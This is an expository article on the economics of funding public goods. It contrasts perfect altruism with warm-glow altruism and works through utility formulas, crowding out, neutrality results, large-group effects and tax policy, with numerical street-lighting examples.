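# Perfect and warm-glow altruism in the funding of public goods

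## Public goods and two ways of caring about them

Economists who study charity and other voluntary payments towards shared benefits distinguish two motives for giving. Under perfect altruism, usually called "pure altruism", a person cares about the total gain produced and not about who produced it. Under warm-glow altruism, a person values their own contribution beyond its share of the total gain, so a dollar they give counts for more than a dollar a stranger gives. Two people with these different motives may give the same amount but respond quite differently when other people start giving more, when a government begins to pay, or when the group of possible donors grows. The difference matters to anyone who depends on such gifts because it can affect which gifts will last.

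### Why public goods run short of money

A public good benefits everyone who wants it, whether or not they paid, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A street lamp is a small example, and Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, discuss a large one, the nuclear deterrent of a military alliance. A new ally does not weaken the threat of retaliation that protects the existing members. If an attack on any one ally would do unacceptable damage to the rest, such as through fallout, the alliance cannot leave that ally unprotected, even if that ally pays nothing.

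Charity fits the definition too. If many people want hungry families to eat, a donation from any one of them brings about what they all want. Such relief is a moral public good, meaning a state of the world that many people want for moral reasons and that, in their view, benefits all of them whoever pays.

Suppose four neighbours have $100 each and can pay into a fund for lighting their street. Every dollar in the fund buys lighting worth 50 cents to each of them, or $2 in all. If everyone pays in all their money, each gets lighting worth $200, compared with the $100 each keeps if nobody pays. But a neighbour who pays in a dollar gets back only 50 cents' worth of lighting, whatever the others do. If one neighbour pays nothing while the other three pay in full, that neighbour ends up with $250 ($100 in cash and lighting worth $150), and the others end up with $150 each. So a neighbour who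 cares only about their own gain does best by paying nothing, and if all four do this, the street gets no lighting.

Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. Cornes and Sandler prefer the term "easy riding", because such people usually pay something, but less than the right amount.

The problem persists even among people who care about others, because donors to a charity are in much the same position as the neighbours. Each would like the work to go ahead, and each can leave it to the rest. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, observe that models in which people care only about a charity's output predict very little giving. Yet Vesterlund reports in *Why Do People Give?* that 90 percent of American households gave to nonprofit organisations in 2000, on average $1,623. This mismatch is a large part of why economists looked for a second motive.

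### A formula for the motives

Take a person with wealth w who gives an amount g and keeps x = w − g. Write G for everyone's giving together, this person's included. Their utility, the quantity that economists suppose a person tries to make as large as possible, is

U = u(x) + a·v(G) + b·h(g)

Here u is the value of what the person keeps, v the value of the total and h the value of the person's own gift. All three functions rise as their amounts rise, but by less and less with each further dollar. The weight a measures how much the total matters and the weight b how much one's own gift matters. Different weights give different types of person:

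| Weight on the total, a | Weight on one's own gift, b | Type |
|---|---|---|
| zero | zero | Indifferent to the good; gives nothing |
| positive | zero | Perfect altruist |
| positive | positive | Warm-glow altruist ("impure altruist" in economics) |
| zero | positive | Pure warm glow |

EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow*, an entry in an online handbook of experimental economics, points out that a warm-glow altruist's gift enters their utility twice, once as part of the total and once in its own right. In the limiting case, pure warm glow, the giver values only their own contribution and is indifferent to the total. Harbaugh (1998), in *What do donations buy?*, gives the example of a tone-deaf businessman who donates to an opera.

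A perfect altruist in this formal sense is someone who wants the good provided and is indifferent to who pays for it. A neighbour who wants the street lit only to find their own front door has a positive a and a zero b, and so counts as one. Psychologists would not call this neighbour an altruist, because they define altruism by the intention to benefit others (see the survey by Ai, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026, *Constructing the Field of Philanthropic and Nonprofit Studies*).

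The formula also simplifies by adding h(g) separately, which makes the glow from a $20 gift the same whether the cause badly needs money or has plenty. Andreoni and Payne doubt this and think the glow depends on the need and on what the gift achieves. Cornes and Sandler use a more general function, in which the private and public benefits of a purchase can reinforce each other. The additive version is easier to work with and adequate as long as we remember that a real donor's b may shift with circumstances.

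A person who chooses g freely goes on giving until one more dollar is worth the same kept or given:

u′(x) = a·v′(G) + b·h′(g)

where the prime marks the value of one more dollar. To put numbers in, let u, v and h all be natural logarithms, for which the value of one more dollar is one divided by the amount already there. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, use the same form apart from a rescaling of the weights. Now make the four neighbours perfect altruists with a = 1. If the other three give $60 between them, the fourth does best by giving $20, which leaves $80 in the pocket and $80 in the fund, so that another dollar is worth 1/80 in either place. All four are in the same position, so each gives $20.

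If the four could bind themselves to equal gifts, they would choose $50 each, for a fund of $200, and all of them would prefer the result. Cornes and Sandler propose the ratio of the actual gift to this one as an index of easy riding. Here it is 20/50, or 0.4, where 1 would mean no easy riding. Perfect altruists easy ride even though they all care about the lighting, because each considers what another dollar in the fund is worth to themselves but not what it is worth to the other three.

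### Where the distinction came from

Early economic work on giving considered only donors' concern for the total amount provided. According to Harbaugh, Mancur Olson assumed in 1965 that people give for the sake of the public good itself and showed that they would provide too little of it. *A Theory of Social Interactions* (Becker, 1974) then added other people's circumstances to standard consumer theory, so that a donor could benefit from a recipient's well-being as from any other good. Becker recognized that people also give to avoid scorn or win acclaim, but left that motive out, reasoning that doing so made the theory only slightly less general.

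In the same paper, Becker also wrote down, for contrast, a utility function with only two terms, the donor's own consumption and the donor's own gift, which amounts to a = 0. He thought it the worse theory because it doesn't imply that people give less when the recipients grow richer. Later writers have credited him with opposite ideas because the paper contains both functions, though he argued only for pure altruism. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues cite him for pure altruism, while Harbaugh says that the idea of giving for a private benefit "probably" had its first formal expression in Becker's paper.

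Cornes and Sandler combined the two in a model where one purchase yields a fixed quantity of a private benefit and a fixed quantity of a public one. The older theory is the special case in which the private quantity is zero. The private benefit need not be a feeling. For example, a country's military budget may buy both deterrence for the whole alliance and conventional forces that the country can pull back to guard its own border. Cornes and Sandler also suggested that charitable activity brings contributors private as well as public benefits.

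James Andreoni gave "warm glow" its name and applied the idea to charity in papers published in 1989 and 1990. In the second, *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, he argued that the mixed motive fits observed patterns of giving better than pure altruism does and can lead to very different policies. Crowding out is a fall in one person's giving caused by a rise in giving by others or by the state. As Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues point out, Andreoni built the model to explain why crowding out is incomplete. Further findings of incomplete crowding out are therefore weak evidence that the model is right.

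### What may lie behind the weight on one's own gift

"Warm glow" is sometimes a pleasant feeling, but Andreoni's 1990 list of motives also included social pressure, guilt and sympathy. Andreoni and Payne admit that the notion is "something of a black box" and say its faintly mocking name was meant as a reminder that nobody had yet looked inside. It could contain at least four things: pleasure, relief from guilt, prestige and a sense of duty. All four give b a positive value, but they need not behave alike.

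Prestige is the easiest to separate from the others, because it needs an audience. Harbaugh uses "warm glow" only for the internal satisfaction of giving, and gives prestige, the benefit of having the amount publicly known, a separate term in the donor's utility. The weight b covers both. A donor may enjoy prestige for itself or may profit from it, if a reputation for generosity brings in business. In either case, the charity controls how much prestige a gift brings, for instance by printing the names of everyone who gave between $500 and $999 under the heading "Patron". Harbaugh quotes George Bernard Shaw, who wrote in 1896 that a millionaire does not care whether his money does good provided he "finds his conscience eased and his social status improved". Shaw's millionaire gives purely for warm glow, which comes from both an eased conscience and prestige.

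Pleasure and guilt are harder to distinguish. Either can lead a person to give $20, but they should produce different feelings about being asked. Evren and Minardi (2011) describe someone with a warm glow as preferring "the freedom to be selfish". Such a person values having the selfish option even while planning not to take it, presumably because giving means more when one could have refused. A person who gives only to relieve guilt has no such reason to welcome the choice, and might well try to avoid being asked.

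A sense of duty may give h yet another shape. Someone who believes they owe a tenth of their income gains a lot from reaching that amount and perhaps nothing from exceeding it, so h rises to that point and then stays flat. Such a person would seem generous until they had given what they think they owe, and then unwilling to give more.

### Why a gift does not reveal its motive

Return to the street, where the other three neighbours are giving $60 and the fourth, with $100, gives $20. With logarithms, the condition for the best gift becomes 1/80 = a/80 + b/20, or more simply

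a + 4b = 1

Any pair of weights that satisfies this equation produces a gift of $20. A perfect altruist with a = 1 and b = 0 gives $20, as does a person moved only by warm glow with a = 0 and b = 0.25, or a mixed type with a = 0.6 and b = 0.1. The treasurer of the lighting fund therefore cannot tell from the receipts which type of person lives at number four. A larger gift would not reveal the motive either, since a stronger motive of either kind could explain it.

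One observed gift is not enough to determine the unknown weights on the two motives. To separate them, a researcher has to change something else and see how the gift changes. If the other neighbours give more, a perfect altruist has reason to give less, but a person moved only by warm glow does not. Hiding the list of donors removes prestige without changing the lamp. A change that alters several things at once is much less useful. For example, a government grant may raise the total, but it may also persuade people that the cause is sound or lead the charity to stop asking for donations.

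### Influence, and what it means for a contribution to last

So far each neighbour has taken the others' giving as fixed, but one person's gift may change what others give. Influence, written r, is the change in other people's total contributions caused by one person giving one more unit. The fund then grows by 1 + r units. With r = 0.5, a gift of $10 adds $15 to the fund, and with r = −0.5 it adds $5.

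Becker gives an early example of negative influence, in which one person gives another money earmarked for a particular good, such as a child's education, and the recipient, who was already paying for some of it, spends less of their own money on it. If the good takes up 20 percent of the recipient's resources, including the gift, and spending on it rises by 2 percent for every 1 percent rise in those resources, the recipient withdraws 60 cents for each earmarked dollar, so r = −0.6. Cornes and Sandler show that influence can also be positive, with a person buying more of a good when others do, if its private and public benefits reinforce each other strongly enough.

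One person's gift influences another's only if it causes the other person to give more or less. When a flood prompts a whole town to donate in the same week, the gifts rise together, but none of them caused the others. People can also have influence and ignore it. Those who take it into account face a different incentive, because a gift that changes what others give adds more or less to the total than its face value.

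A contribution is sustainable if its giver still wants to make it after circumstances change. The term has three senses, one for each way circumstances can change.

The $20 gifts of the four perfect altruists are sustainable because none of them wants to change their own gift given what the others are giving. Gifts of $50 each would suit all four best, but they are not sustainable. If three neighbours have put $150 in the fund and the fourth has given nothing, the fourth values another dollar in the fund at 1/150 and a dollar in the pocket at 1/100, and so keeps the money.

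Cornes and Sandler distinguish two kinds of free riding that can arise as a group grows. A person free rides in an absolute sense if their contribution tends to zero, and in a relative sense if it tends to zero as a share of what would be best for the group. A shrinking contribution may not be free riding in the relative sense. If a street needs only one lamp, for example, each household needs to contribute less as the number of households grows.

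Finally, the situation may repeat. If the collector comes every month, then by the third visit the neighbours know what the others gave and whether the lamp works, and they may no longer enjoy the visits. The formula describes a single decision, so only evidence can settle whether a and b stay the same from month to month.

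## Theory: what each motive predicts when others or the state give more

How a household responds when someone else starts paying for the lighting can help separate the two motives, if we know who is paying and where they got the money.

### One household, with and without a tax

Suppose a household has $100 and its neighbours give $20 between them. The council then taxes the household $10 and spends the money on the lighting, while the neighbours still give $20. From here on, the total, G, includes the council's money.

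If the household is perfectly altruistic, with utility ln x + ln G, it gives until the money it has left equals the total in the fund. Before the tax, 100 − g = 20 + g, so it gives $40 and the fund holds $60. After the tax, 90 − g = 30 + g, so it gives $30 and the fund still holds $60. The household keeps $60 for itself in both cases, and the street has no more lighting after the tax than before.

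A household moved only by warm glow, with utility ln x + ln g, gives half of its money, which is $50 before the tax and $45 after it. It gives less because it is poorer, and would have cut its gift by the same amount if the council had spent the $10 on something else. The fund rises from $70 to $75.

With both motives, ln x + ln G + ln g, the household gives until

1/(100 − g) = 1/(20 + g) + 1/g

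which rearranges to 3g² − 160g − 2000 = 0 and gives g ≈ 63.8. The tax changes the condition to 1/(90 − g) = 1/(30 + g) + 1/g, whose solution is g ≈ 56.1. The gift has fallen by $7.70 for a tax of $10, so crowding out is about 77 percent.

Now suppose there is no tax, and a former resident sends the fund $10. The household is no poorer, so only its concern for the total can make it give less.

| Utility | Gift at first | After a $10 tax spent on the good | After a $10 gift from outside |
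|---|---|---|---|
| ln x + ln G (perfect altruism) | $40 | $30 | $35 |
| ln x + ln g (pure warm glow) | $50 | $45 | $50 |
| ln x + ln G + ln g (both) | $63.80 | $56.10 | $62.60 |

The outside gift crowds out 50 percent under perfect altruism, nothing under pure warm glow and about 12 percent under the mixture. A researcher who measures crowding out of 50 percent can therefore infer little about motive without knowing who paid, because the result could come from an untaxed perfect altruist or from a taxed household that gives only for the warm glow.

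A warm-glow altruist's crowding out depends on how much others already give, as Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues stress, so the mixed household's 77 percent is not fixed. If the neighbours give $200 instead of $20, crowding out from the same tax falls to 60 percent, because another dollar matters less in a larger fund and warm glow accounts for more of the gift. A perfect altruist with $100 and this utility stops giving once others supply $100, so it gives nothing in this case.

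### The neutrality result

The perfect altruist's exact offset does not depend on logarithms. Write G₋ for what everyone else puts in, the council included. Since x = w − g and G = G₋ + g,

x + G = w + G₋

The right-hand side is the household's own wealth plus other people's contributions, which economists call its social income. A perfect altruist in effect divides this sum between private spending and the public good, but it can't choose a level of the good below G₋. A tax of t spent on the good takes t from w and adds t to G₋. Social income stays the same, so the household wants the same division as before and gives t less to reach it.

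The argument extends to a whole street. If every household cuts its gift by the amount of its own tax, the total given by the council and the other households rises, for each household, by exactly that household's tax, so its own cut is the right response. Peter Warr published the result in the early 1980s, and *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) generalised it and showed that the equilibrium is unique.

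A version of the proof by Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, shows why the distribution of wealth drops out. Let sᵢ(G) be the social income at which contributor i would choose a total of G. In equilibrium every contributor has wᵢ + G − gᵢ = sᵢ(G). Adding this up over n contributors, whose gifts sum to G, gives

Σwᵢ + (n − 1)G = Σsᵢ(G)

Only the contributors' combined wealth appears in the equation. If people who grow richer want more of both the public good and other things, the equation has a single solution, and moving money from one contributor to another cannot change it. With our logarithmic utility, sᵢ(G) = 2G, so for four neighbours with $100 each the equation is 400 + 3G = 8G, and G = $80, as in the earlier example. If $10 moves from one neighbour to another, the first gives $10 instead of $20, the second gives $30 instead of $20, and all four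 still keep $80 for themselves.

This claim is stronger than saying that a fall in gifts partly offsets a tax, so it needs stronger conditions. The most important is that everyone who pays the tax was already giving at least that much. A tax of $10 on each of the four neighbours leaves the fund at $80, but a tax of $30 each raises it to $120, because nobody can give less than zero. A government can therefore always increase the total by taxing people more than they were giving.

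The council can also tax people who were giving nothing. Suppose a fifth household on the street has $60 and prefers to keep its money when the fund already holds $80. If the council taxes this household $10 and spends the money on lighting, the other four cut their gifts from $20 to $18 each, and the total rises to $82. The street gets only $2 of extra lighting from the $10 tax, so crowding out is 80 percent, even though the four contributors paid none of the tax.

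A less obvious condition for neutrality is that contributors take the prices of other goods as given. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality fails if they allow for their own effect on those prices, even when all contributors are identical. This matters little for a street but could matter when the contributors are countries. Wide inequality also makes it less likely that everybody contributes, as the lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) point out.

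A transfer that changes who contributes can raise total utility even when it makes incomes less equal. If $30 moves from one of the four neighbours to another, leaving them with $70 and $130, the poorer one stops giving. The other three raise the fund to $82.50 and each have $82.50 left, and the sum of the four neighbours' utilities goes up. Faias and colleagues report a general theorem that an equal distribution of income does not maximise welfare in this model, because some inequality is needed to make someone stop contributing.

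They also describe a result that Cornes and Sandler published in 2000, in which poor non-contributors give money to a rich contributor and everyone gains. Suppose one household has $200 and gives $100 to the fund, while three others with $80 each give nothing. If each of the three gives the rich household $1, it puts half of the $3 into the fund. Each poor household values the extra $1.50 of lighting at 1.50/100, or 0.015, and the lost dollar at 1/80, or 0.0125. Nobody would make the transfer alone, because one dollar adds only 50 cents to the fund. Everyone gains because the theory treats each dollar in the fund as benefiting every household. I doubt that anyone would recommend such transfers as a tax policy.

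### Andreoni's altruism coefficient

Andreoni regarded the neutrality predictions as "very extreme and implausible", and his 1990 paper replaced them with a measure of how far each person departs from perfect altruism. The altruism coefficient, α, can be read as follows: give someone one more dollar, hold the total G fixed, and α is the part of the dollar they would add to their gift. In the notation used here,

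α = u″(x) / [u″(x) + b·h″(g)]

where the double prime marks how quickly the value of one more dollar falls. With b = 0 the coefficient is 1. A perfect altruist who has settled on private spending of $60 and a fund of $60 has no use for an extra dollar at home if the fund stays at $60, and so passes all of it on. The mixed household in the example has α ≈ 0.76. The name is a little misleading, because pure warm glow does not bring α down to zero. The household that gives half of whatever it has would give half of the extra dollar, so its α is 0.5.

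The coefficient also determines how redistribution affects total giving. Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, add up the responses of a whole group and find that each person's change in income counts in proportion to that person's coefficient. Moving a dollar from person j to person i therefore changes the total in proportion to αᵢ − αⱼ. A small transfer is neutral if the two coefficients are equal, even if neither person is a perfect altruist, and raises the total if the money goes to the more altruistic person.

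Suppose a perfect altruist and a pure warm-glow giver have $100 each. The warm-glow giver gives $50 and the altruist adds $25, so the fund holds $75. If $10 moves from the warm-glow giver to the altruist, the warm-glow giver's gift drops to $45, the altruist's rises to $32.50, and the fund grows to $77.50. Total funding would also be $77.50 if the council taxed the warm-glow giver $10 and spent it on lighting, because giving a dollar to a perfect altruist who is already contributing raises the total by as much as spending that dollar directly on the good.

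This changes the advice on whom to tax. Chung (2024) compares the two recommendations in *Differentiated Public Goods*. In Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's model, a government that wants to increase total funding may have to tax the poor, who give nothing and so have no gifts to cut. In Andreoni's, it should tax the people who most enjoy giving. Both recommendations direct the tax at whoever will cut back least, regardless of whether that is fair.

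Suppose the council instead offers a subsidy. It raises $10 from the household in the first example, pays 10 cents towards every dollar the household gives, and spends the rest on the lighting. A perfect altruist who understands the council's budget sees that giving a dollar costs 90 cents and leaves the council with 10 cents less to spend on lamps. The street therefore gains 90 cents of lighting for 90 cents, as it would without the subsidy. The household cuts its out-of-pocket giving from $40 to $30, and the total stays at $60.

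The subsidy is a real discount for the pure warm-glow giver, who now pays 90 cents for the warm glow of giving a dollar. With logarithmic utility, this giver pays $45 out of pocket, records a gift of $50, and the fund reaches $75, the same as under direct spending. The totals match because logarithmic utility makes people spend a fixed share of their wealth on giving, whatever its price. If giving rises by more than 1 percent for each 1 percent cut in its price, the subsidy raises more for the fund than direct spending does. Andreoni calls this threshold the "gold standard" for tax relief on donations.

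Perfect altruists will also respond to a subsidy that does not come out of the good's own budget. Faias and colleagues cite Varian's demonstration that two contributors can both end up better off if each subsidises the other's gifts.

### What happens as the group grows

Neutrality concerns people who already give. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, found that under perfect altruism the fraction of the population who give shrinks to zero as the economy grows.

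Suppose all households have utility ln x + ln G and differ only in wealth, which is spread evenly up to $100. In equilibrium, every contributor keeps the same amount, equal to the total in the fund, and any household with less than that gives nothing. Adding households adds potential givers at the top of the distribution. Their gifts raise the total, and with it the wealth a household must have before it gives, so poorer households stop contributing. Four households give out of 10, 13 out of 100, about 140 out of 10,000, and about 1,400 out of a million. Even with a million households, the fund holds less than $100, because it equals what each contributor keeps after giving, which must be less than the richest household's wealth.

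As Chung recounts, Andreoni compared this prediction with data on American giving, where even the poorest quarter of households gave an average of $70 in 1971. No plausible adjustment to the numbers would reconcile the two. Perfect altruism, at least towards a single shared good, therefore cannot explain why most donors give to a large charity.

Adding warm glow to altruism closes the gap. Ribar and Wilhelm showed that in a very large group, this mixed motive usually predicts either no crowding out or complete crowding out, and predicts partial crowding out only by mathematical coincidence. Before their work, the usual view was that it predicts partial crowding out in every case.

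The number of donors affects crowding out in two opposing ways. When an outsider adds a dollar, the first warm-glow altruist offsets a fraction of it, the next offsets a fraction of what remains, and enough donors could offset the whole dollar. But more donors also mean a larger total, and the larger the total, the less each donor cares about one more dollar in it. The net effect depends on how quickly that concern fades, and with logarithmic utility it fades fast. The table gives the share of a small outside grant that N identical households with $100 each crowd out.

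| Number of donors | Perfect altruists (ln x + ln G) | Warm-glow altruists (ln x + ln G + ln g) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 4 | 80% | 9% |
| 10 | 91% | 4% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.5% |

The gifts differ in the same way. A hundred perfect altruists give 99 cents each, while a hundred warm-glow altruists give slightly over $50 each, almost exactly what they would give if they didn't care about the total. They still care about the lighting, but another dollar would hardly change it, so they decide whether to give the last dollar based on the glow.

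Ribar and Wilhelm worked an example in which donors put nine times as much weight on the total as on their own gift, and a tax on the donors pays for the grant. Crowding out still fell from 70 percent with one donor to 37 percent with ten, 15 percent with fifty and 9 percent with a hundred. They offered this as a reason why laboratory experiments, which have few participants, find more crowding out than studies of large charities do. Both findings could be correct even if the people studied have the same motives.

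In a large group, a tax-financed grant reduces donors' gifts only because the tax makes them poorer. Each donor cuts their gift by the amount they would have given out of the lost income. In the examples here that is half the tax, because equal weights in the logarithms make people unrealistically generous. A household that gives two cents of each extra dollar would cut its gift by only 20 cents if taxed $10.

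The result depends on the warm glow persisting as total giving grows. Ribar and Wilhelm give the counterexample of a donor who counts their own dollars twice, with utility ln x + ln(G + g), leaving out the weights. This donor is a warm-glow altruist by any ordinary definition, but in a large group of such donors, an outside grant crowds out giving dollar for dollar, as it does with perfect altruists. Once the cause has plenty of money, a doubled dollar is worth little more to them than a single one.

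Yildirim (2014), in *Andreoni-McGuire Algorithm and the Limits of Warm-Glow Giving*, turned this into a general test. A person's free-riding level is the total at which they stop giving. It is $100 for the perfect altruist with $100 and $200 for the donor who counts their own dollars twice. The household with ln g in its utility has no such level, because its first dollar of giving is always worth more to it than the dollar kept. As the economy grows, crowding out becomes complete if everyone's free-riding level is finite, and goes to zero if a non-negligible share of people would never stop giving.

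A donor will keep giving as the group grows only if warm glow is strong enough to justify a gift without any concern for the total. A weaker glow merely delays the point at which the donor stops giving. The donors still giving to a very large charity are therefore a selected group, and finding warm glow among them is poor evidence about people who never gave or who gave when the charity was small.

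All of these models add donors while keeping the need fixed, though both usually increase as a country's population grows. Echazu and Nocetti (2015) defended altruism with a model that separates caring donors from beneficiaries who contribute nothing, as described in Banerjee (2025), *Contribution to a public good with altruistic preferences*. This separation lets us ask what happens if both groups grow.

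Suppose perfect altruists care about the sum of all recipients' well-being, and there is always one recipient for every ten donors. If each recipient's well-being is the logarithm of what they receive, a city of a million donors behaves like a hundred thousand separate groups of ten. More than a third of households keep giving however large the city becomes, so perfectly altruistic giving can persist in a growing group as long as need grows with it. But crowding out remains strong. As in the ten-donor row of the table, an outside grant reduces giving by 91 percent of the grant when donors are identical, and a grant funded by a tax on existing donors still reduces giving by its full amount. Perfect altruism therefore needs a further assumption to explain weak crowding out.

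### Two other explanations of weak crowding out

In 2004, Brian Duncan proposed "impact philanthropy", in which donors value the difference their own gift makes to what the charity produces. This motive is between perfect altruism and warm glow because donors care about results, but only the results of their own gift.

Impact philanthropy's prediction about crowding out depends on details that the idea does not specify. Suppose the fund produces lighting worth ln G, so that a gift of g on top of G₋ makes a difference of ln(G₋ + g) − ln G₋, and the donor values the gift in proportion to that difference. The donor does not control G₋, so the second term does not affect the decision. The donor in the first example then gives $40 before the tax and $30 after it, exactly like a perfect altruist. The two differ in how they feel about other people's gifts. When a former resident sends $10, the perfect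 altruist is pleased, but the impact philanthropist is sorry because a gift of their own would now make less difference.

If the value of making a difference itself diminishes, so that utility depends on the logarithm of the difference, the same donor gives about $38.10 at first, $36.70 after the tax, and $40.20 after the outside gift. Crowding out under the tax is then only 14 percent, and the outside gift causes crowding in because the donor spends more to make up for lost impact. As others' gifts grow without limit, this donor's gift approaches $50, and the donor becomes indistinguishable from one motivated purely by warm glow. Impact philanthropy can therefore explain weak crowding out, but it can explain strong crowding out just as well. A better test is to look for donors who would rather other people gave less, or who leave a cause when it stops being neglected.

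Chung keeps perfect altruism but drops the assumption that all charity is one good. People favour different causes, so if you give only to animal protection and I give only to journalism, neither of us can rely on the other to fund our favourite cause. In Chung's simplest case, two people want the same two goods in different proportions, and each pays for only one. The outcome is as good as a benevolent planner could arrange. Chung admits to having "pulled many strings" to get that result, which weakens once each cause has several supporters who can free ride on one another.

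Whether free riding returns in full depends on how a society grows. Chung uses New York as an example. If the city grows by admitting people much like those already there, each cause gains more and more supporters, and giving falls towards zero as a share of wealth. If newcomers bring new concerns, the number of causes grows too, which limits the number of supporters per cause, and there can be an equilibrium in which everyone keeps giving a steady share of their wealth.

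The effect of government money then depends on where it goes. Suppose the state taxes someone who gives to animal protection and spends the money on journalism. If an extra dollar of private spending is always worth the same to this person, the gift to animals does not change. If good journalism makes animal protection more worth having, the gift goes up. When people regard each other's causes as harmful, spending on one cause can instead make another less worth supporting. In Chung's polarised society, each side's donations make the other side less eager to donate to its own cause.

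I find this a convincing explanation of why total government spending on charitable activities barely changes total giving. It is less convincing for a grant to a charity that already has a hundred thousand donors, because those donors have all picked the same cause, and within a cause Chung's model has the same free riding as the older model. Chung notes that the early studies behind Andreoni's low figures for crowding out used only aggregate data. Later researchers matched grants to gifts charity by charity, and Ribar and Wilhelm report that their estimates stayed small. Warm glow can explain these small estimates, but differentiation alone cannot easily explain them unless donors also distinguish between programmes within a charity.

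*Warm-Glow Giving in Networks with Multiple Public Goods* (Richefort, 2017) combines the two ideas in a model where people can belong to several overlapping groups, each with its own public good, and feel a separate warm glow from each gift. Small redistributions are sometimes neutral in this model. More often, their effect depends on people's altruism coefficients and on which groups they share, so one transfer can raise the supply of one good and lower that of another.

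### When altruists give too much

In every model so far, the altruist cares about the public good. Banerjee considers altruists who care about the well-being of everyone else in the group, including what they have to live on. If everybody contributes, the group still provides too little of the good. But if the poor contribute nothing and the rich have no way to send them money, the group can provide too much of it.

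For example, one person has $190 and another has $10. Both have private utility ln x + ln G, and each gives the other's utility half the weight of their own. The poor person contributes nothing. The rich person, who values the public good for both of them, contributes three fifths of $190, or $114. A planner who weighed the two equally and could divide up all $200 would spend only $100 on the public good and give each person $50. The rich person overspends on the public good because it is the only way they can help the poor person, who would rather have more private consumption.

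If the rich person can hand over cash, they transfer about $23 and the fund falls to $100, the planner's figure. Banerjee concludes that public goods cannot replace income support where inequality is extreme, however altruistic the rich may be. A large and lasting contribution may also be a second-best substitute for another kind of gift, so the size of a fund can be a misleading sign of how well the group is doing.

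### Should the glow count as a benefit?

Suppose a council can light a street by taxing a resident $50 or by leaving the resident to give $50 voluntarily. Either way, the street gets the same lamps and the resident has the same amount of money left. If the resident enjoys giving, is the second arrangement better?

Diamond (2006), in *Optimal tax treatment of private contributions for public goods*, shows that motives for giving affect which donations the government should subsidise. In his model, there is a case for subsidising high earners' donations even if nobody feels a warm glow. A high earner considering an easier, worse-paid job knows that taking it would end their subsidised donation and slightly reduce the public good. This makes the easier job less attractive and lets the government tax high earners somewhat more. If people do feel a glow but the government doesn't count it as part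 of their welfare, low earners' donations should get no subsidy. If the government does count it, it may be right to subsidise both groups at roughly similar rates.

The argument for counting warm glow when judging a policy is that people act on this preference, and economists normally respect the preferences people act on. Diamond gives three reasons for hesitating to count it.

One is practical. People enjoy donating to a public good, but they also enjoy voting for it, campaigning for it and persuading others to give. If a government replaces a public programme with subsidised donations and counts only the donors' glow, it will record a gain even if the people who campaigned successfully for the programme have lost just as much satisfaction. Diamond thinks that counting none of these feelings may be more accurate than counting only one.

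The glow also depends on how the donor sees the situation, and it may disappear if the donor learns that the government underfunded the street to create an opportunity for generosity. Some of the glow may be relief from pressure to give, in which case the donor might have been happier if nobody had asked.

The philosophical reason comes from Peter Hammond's work on altruism. A measure of social welfare already includes the benefit to everyone who uses the lamps. If donors feel good because those people benefit, adding the donors' feelings counts the same benefit twice. Diamond also appeals to intuition about spending resources to produce warm glows: "Somehow this does not seem like a good use of resources."

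These objections are not equally strong. Double counting is a serious worry for the term a·v(G) to the extent that a donor values the total for other people's sake. It is much less of a worry for b·h(g), because the pleasure of having given the money oneself isn't part of any recipient's benefit. A defender of warm glow could answer the practical objection by asking for accounts that also include the campaigners' feelings, though nobody has a good way to measure them.

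The point about pressure is harder to answer. Suppose one donor's utility from giving is h(g) and another's is h(g) − K, where K is the discomfort of having a collector at the door. Because K does not depend on how much they give, both donors give the same amount and respond in the same way to taxes, grants and subsidies, even though the first is glad the collector came and the second wishes the collector had not. The theory of crowding out in this section cannot distinguish between them, so evidence that people give from warm glow does not show that being asked made them better off.

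## Theory: how influence over other contributors changes the incentive to give

Suppose a person who takes their own influence into account is deciding whether to give one more unit, at a cost of c to themselves. For a single small step, a and b can stand for constant marginal values. Each unit added to the total is worth a to this person, and each unit they give themselves is worth a further b. If the gift changes other people's contributions by r, the total grows by 1 + r, and the person gives when

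a(1 + r) + b ≥ c

Influence over other contributors multiplies only a, the part of the motive that depends on the total. The warm glow, b, comes from giving the unit oneself, so it is the same whether others follow or drop out.

### Two donors who differ only in their response to influence

As an illustration, suppose a perfect altruist has a = 0.8 and b = 0, and a warm-glow altruist has a = 0.2 and b = 0.6. Without influence over other contributors, giving one more unit is worth 0.8 to each, so at any given cost either both give or neither does.

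| Influence, r | Value to the perfect altruist | Value to the warm-glow altruist |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.00 |

When giving a dollar costs a dollar, the perfect altruist starts giving once r reaches 0.25, meaning that every four dollars given lead others to give one more. The warm-glow altruist starts only at r = 1, when others match every dollar. If tax relief cuts the cost of giving a dollar to 60 cents, but each dollar given reduces other people's giving by 50 cents, then r = −0.5. The perfect altruist now values giving a dollar at 40 cents and stops, while the warm-glow altruist values it at 70 cents and continues.

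Whether a contribution lasts therefore depends on whether others respond by giving more or less. The perfect altruist is more likely to start giving if others follow, and more likely to stop if they don't. At a cost of 1, the perfect altruist stops giving if r falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

The example assumes that people feel a warm glow only about money from their own pocket. Someone who organises a street collection may be just as proud of the neighbours' gifts. If k is the fraction of the usual glow that a person feels for a dollar they inspired, the condition becomes

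a(1 + r) + b(1 + kr) ≥ c

With k = 1, the warm-glow altruist values the unit at 0.8(1 + r), as the perfect altruist does. With k = 0.5, they start giving at r = 0.4. Pride may also be lopsided, because people hear about the gifts they inspired but rarely about the ones they displaced. A donor with k = 1 for inspired gifts and k = 0 for displaced ones would give in both of the situations above, at a cost of 1 with r = 0.25 and at a cost of 0.6 with r = −0.5. So a strong response to positive influence does not prove that a donor is a perfect altruist.

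### Early givers who leave the gap for others

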